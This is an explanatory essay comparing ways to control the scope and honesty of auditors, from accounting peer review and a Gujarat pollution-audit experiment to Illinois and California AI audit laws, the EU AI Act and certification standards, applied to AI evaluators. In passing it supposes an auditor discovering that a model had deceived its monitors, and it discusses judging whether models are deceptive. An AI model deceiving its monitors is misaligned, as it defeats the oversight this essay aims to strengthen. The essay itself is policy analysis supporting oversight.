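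American accounting firms used to check each other through peer review. In late 2001, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls and found them adequate, just as the Enron scandal was destroying Andersen. Peer reviewers understand the work and cost little, but they may be lenient because the other firms will also review them.

Crowe reports National Audit Office figures that show how much an audit's rating can depend on the reviewer. External reviewers found that all the financial audits they examined met the office's quality standards, while internal reviewers passed only 71%. For value-for-money reports, external reviewers passed 95% and internal reviewers 83%. The external reviewers may have been more lenient, or the two groups may have looked at different audits or applied the standards differently. Publishing only the external figures would have made the office's work look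 better than its own reviewers judged it to be.

AI evaluators could review each other's work now, without a new law. AISI and Anthropic have said they intend METR to review their incidents. A useful review would compare the scope agreement with a list of what the evaluators opened, tested and published, and report any unauthorised or missing work. The AI Evaluator Forum could reduce the risk of mutual favours by drawing reviewers by lot and stopping two organisations from reviewing each other within the same few years.

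### Courts and expiry dates

Courts can stop an auditor who misuses legal powers, but this may take years. In the late 1980s, Westminster City Council sold council homes in closely contested wards to people it expected to vote Conservative. Opponents complained to the council's auditor, John Magill, in 1989. He announced his provisional findings at a press conference in 1994, and ruled two years later that the council's leader, Shirley Porter, and others owed the council more than £30 million. A lower court overturned his finding, but the House of Lords restored it in December 2001. Porter had argued that the press conference showed Magill was biased. The Lords called the press conference an error of judgement but found no real possibility of bias.

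The case took 12 years. A company that could contest every request for documents in this way might exhaust a small evaluator's resources. Courts also hear mostly from people whom an auditor has harmed by doing too much. Tobacco companies sued the FDA when it claimed authority over cigarettes, but anyone suing the FDA for failing to regulate cigarettes would have had a weak case.

A legislature can limit how far an investigation grows by making the mandate expire. The American law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. Kenneth Starr took over an investigation into President Bill Clinton's property dealings in Arkansas in 1994. By 1998 he was investigating whether Clinton had lied about an affair with a White House intern. Many Americans saw this as mission creep, but a panel of three judges had extended Starr's mandate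 at the attorney general's request.

Requiring an outsider's permission therefore does not guarantee that a mandate stays narrow. An attorney general who refused would have looked as if she were protecting the president who appointed her. But the requirement did make clear who was responsible for the extension. Both parties had suffered from such investigations by June 1999, when Congress let the law expire.

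An expiry date prevents a temporary body from becoming permanent by default. It can also make the body cautious as the date approaches, or give influence to those it examines, as the FDA's fee negotiations do every five years. It might be better to put an expiry date on an AI evaluator's access to each kind of record than on the evaluator itself. For example, an embedded evaluator could have six months to read monitoring logs and would need a new reason to continue. Someone other than the developer would have to decide on renewals, so that the developer could not let access lapse just before a critical report.

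### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of changing how auditors get their work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. The auditors measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay them, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

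Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen factories had audits under new rules, while the rest kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

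- The factory no longer chose its auditor, because the experiment assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audits and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

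Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could heavily penalize extreme violations.

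Some auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported much more honestly for factories under the new rules than for factories that had hired them directly. Because these were the same people with the same training, the experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty can depend on who hires, pays and checks them. It is also a reason for caution about relying on the character of any evaluator whose work nobody repeats.

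The experiment cannot show how much each change would have achieved alone, because the factories received them as a package. Reports became more accurate after the payments for accuracy began, but by then the other changes had been in place for a year. The new system also cost more, because the fees were higher than many factories had been paying and the repeat measurements needed funding. Gujarat considered the results good enough to adopt random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

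Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy for under-reach. The auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure and almost no discretion about what else to examine, so the experiment could not detect mission creep. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please might feel freer to pursue other subjects. A similar experiment on scope would need to give auditors some discretion and record how they used it.

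AI evaluators would also be harder to check, because two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeat checks would work best on narrower facts, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it listed and copied the results correctly. Random assignment would require enough qualified evaluators, and developers would have to agree to admit whichever one they were assigned.

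### Illinois: audits without inspectors

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the law's terms, but it is an intermediate text and may differ in places from the Act he signed.

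The bill applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a plan, called a framework, for managing risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. From 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the section that requires the framework.

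The bill fixes the subject of the audit, but the developer writes much of the standard. The bill lists ten topics the developer's framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, but does not set the thresholds. Suppose a framework counts a model as dangerous only if it can guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon. The auditor can check whether the developer applied this threshold, but the bill does not require the auditor to assess whether it is too high. The developer can also narrow what the auditor checks by narrowing the promises in its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

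The bill requires that auditors have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. It does not say who decides what is necessary, so a dispute like Apollo's with OpenAI could happen again. The developer may require auditors to read records on its premises, forbid them to copy anything and restrict their notes. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but limits on notes could make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's reasoning afterwards.

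The bill has few provisions for holding auditors to their task. Auditors must have technical experience, disclose conflicts of interest, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for advanced AI. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But no authority licenses or inspects auditors, and only developers can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the audit report, but the developer may redact it first, and neither office has a right to the auditor's working papers.

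The Illinois system is close to Gujarat's old one, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the work. Illinois has removed the crudest incentive by banning fees that depend on results, but auditors can still lose next year's contract, and that risk was probably the stronger influence on Gujarat's auditors.

Congress or a federal agency could also change what Illinois audits cover. Under the bill, a developer may instead comply with a federal law or guidance document if the state has found the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, at least substantially equivalent. The bill has no procedure for an auditor who wants to widen the scope during an audit.

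### California: rules for auditors

California has done almost the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. From January 2029, an auditor will have to join a state registry before checking an AI system's controls for compliance with state law, according to the text of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor to the Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry. After giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem, the agency can remove the auditor from the registry, ending its right to do this work in California.

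AB 1405 covers several conflicts of interest that voluntary codes have left to evaluators' judgement. Auditors may not check a system they helped to design or operate. Individuals may not discuss a job with the company during the audit, as one of METR's evaluators did while assessing Anthropic. They also may not audit work for which they were materially responsible as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. An organisation like Goodfire, which both monitors OpenAI's models and helps to correct them, would probably have to choose between the two roles.

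The law also requires auditors to report the audit's scope, anything within it that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their access. A company could still restrict an audit, but readers of the full report could see that it had. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final law bans job talks only during the audit and has no general rule on confidential information. An auditor who used a company's secrets for another client might break a contract or trade secrets law, but would not clearly break AB 1405. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could restore a confidentiality rule before the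 registry opens.

Accountants licensed by California can follow their own professional rules instead of many of these requirements. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the state's accountancy board for investigation. The board has long experience disciplining accountants, but it will probably need help judging whether a test of an AI model was sound.

The registry may be expensive for a small field. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the law. If fees from 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law would probably not cover most of METR's and Apollo's current work, because they mainly test models and safeguards without checking compliance with a state law.

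A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, called "independent verification organisations" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide how to choose them and when to suspend them. Possible grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

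An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write standards for these assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Under the final version, each applicant proposes its own tests, measures and methods, and the agency considers these when deciding whether to approve the applicant. This suits a young science in which officials might easily choose the wrong test, but it gives an organisation considerable power to define its own task. The law leaves the scope of each assessment to the organisation and its client. It specifies no consequence for going beyond that scope, though the agency could suspend an organisation whose conduct gives reason to doubt its integrity.

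SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these approved organisations, and Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes it as a flexible, voluntary framework. Developers still have some reason to hire one, because a court can take an audit into account when hearing a claim that a developer's system caused harm. This incentive could also encourage developers to look for the approved organisation with the least demanding methods.

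### The EU AI Office and certification standards

The EU's AI Act limits the purposes for which its evaluators can examine a model. Under Article 92, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The Commission can request access through the model's usual interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

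The Commission can widen an evaluation by making another request, but only for one of those purposes. Its officials must also protect trade secrets and ask only for data that is strictly necessary. A developer can refuse a request it thinks excessive and contest the resulting fine, but it risks paying up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These limits are better suited to preventing mission creep than anything in the American laws. They do less to prevent under-reach, since the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require it to.

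ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI. The client proposes which parts of its business the certificate should cover, and the certifier checks that this boundary is reasonable. Certifiers may not advise the clients they certify. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, whereas Illinois has no such inspectors. Clients are checked at least once a year, and certificates expire after three years unless the client passes again.

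A certificate of this kind shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but not how its models behave. A company could obtain one that covers its customer service department but not its research laboratory, so readers need to check the certificate's scope as well as its name.

The table compares who controls the scope of each examination and who controls the examiner.

| Rule | Who sets the scope | Who may widen it | Who checks the examiner | Main gap |
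|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, with the developer writing the framework | The legislature, or the developer by promising more | No dedicated body | Dangers outside the framework |
| California AB 1405 | The client, according to the state law that applies | Not stated | The Government Operations Agency or the accountancy board | Later use of confidential information |
| California SB 813 | The organisation and its client | The organisation and its client | The Government Operations Agency | Work beyond the agreed scope |
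| EU AI Act | The Act and the Commission's request | The Commission, for the same purposes | The Court of Justice, if a developer brings a case | No duty to evaluate a model |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The client, with the certifier's agreement | The client, by applying for more | A national accreditation body | How individual models behave |

None of the three American laws specifies what an auditor should do after finding a serious danger outside the audit's scope. In Illinois, developers must report certain incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the law protects employees responsible for dealing with serious incidents if they warn officials about a catastrophic risk. Because this protection is for employees, an outside auditor would probably not have it. An auditor who found that a model had deceived its monitors could tell the developer, but might break her confidentiality terms by telling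 the attorney general. The state could solve much of this problem by extending the protection to auditors.

### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors more control over their scope than any of these laws do. Auditors would follow a standard process but could choose their own methods and "adjust scope as issues emerge". They could also set their own criteria, which would close the gap in Illinois that lets a developer write the criteria it is audited against. The proposed scope is very broad, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and effects on society such as addiction to AI, and it extends to the company's management as well as its models.

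This is a good remedy for under-reach, but a mandate that broad would let an auditor justify examining almost anything. Several contributors to the proposal worked for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could expect to benefit from greater freedom, although the proposal notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Rules could reasonably require an auditor who needs to change the scope during an audit to record the reason and notify whoever approved the original scope. Notice might be enough for a small change, but the auditor should have to wait for a decision before taking up a new subject, such as moving from cybersecurity to the company's treatment of its staff.

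The proposal recommends a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The new body could also decide disputes about scope, which the PCAOB does not normally do for companies and their auditors. It would need experts who do not expect to work for the organisations they inspect. The KPMG case showed how badly inspection can go wrong when they do, even in a much larger profession. Given the PCAOB's recent history, the new body should probably also have funding and leaders that a single hostile administration could not easily remove.

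Two of the proposal's other ideas would restrain auditors more directly. Laws could protect auditors from legal claims if they acted in good faith and followed established practice. An auditor who searched unrelated records would risk losing that protection. Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. If an auditor approved a monitoring system in March and the company replaced it in April, the approval would lapse, and the auditor would need a new reason to return.

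The White House Accord is voluntary, so nobody can use it to force a company to accept a particular audit scope or to discipline an auditor who exceeds one. If OpenAI replaced a critical evaluator with a milder one, it could still say it was working with an outsider as it had promised.
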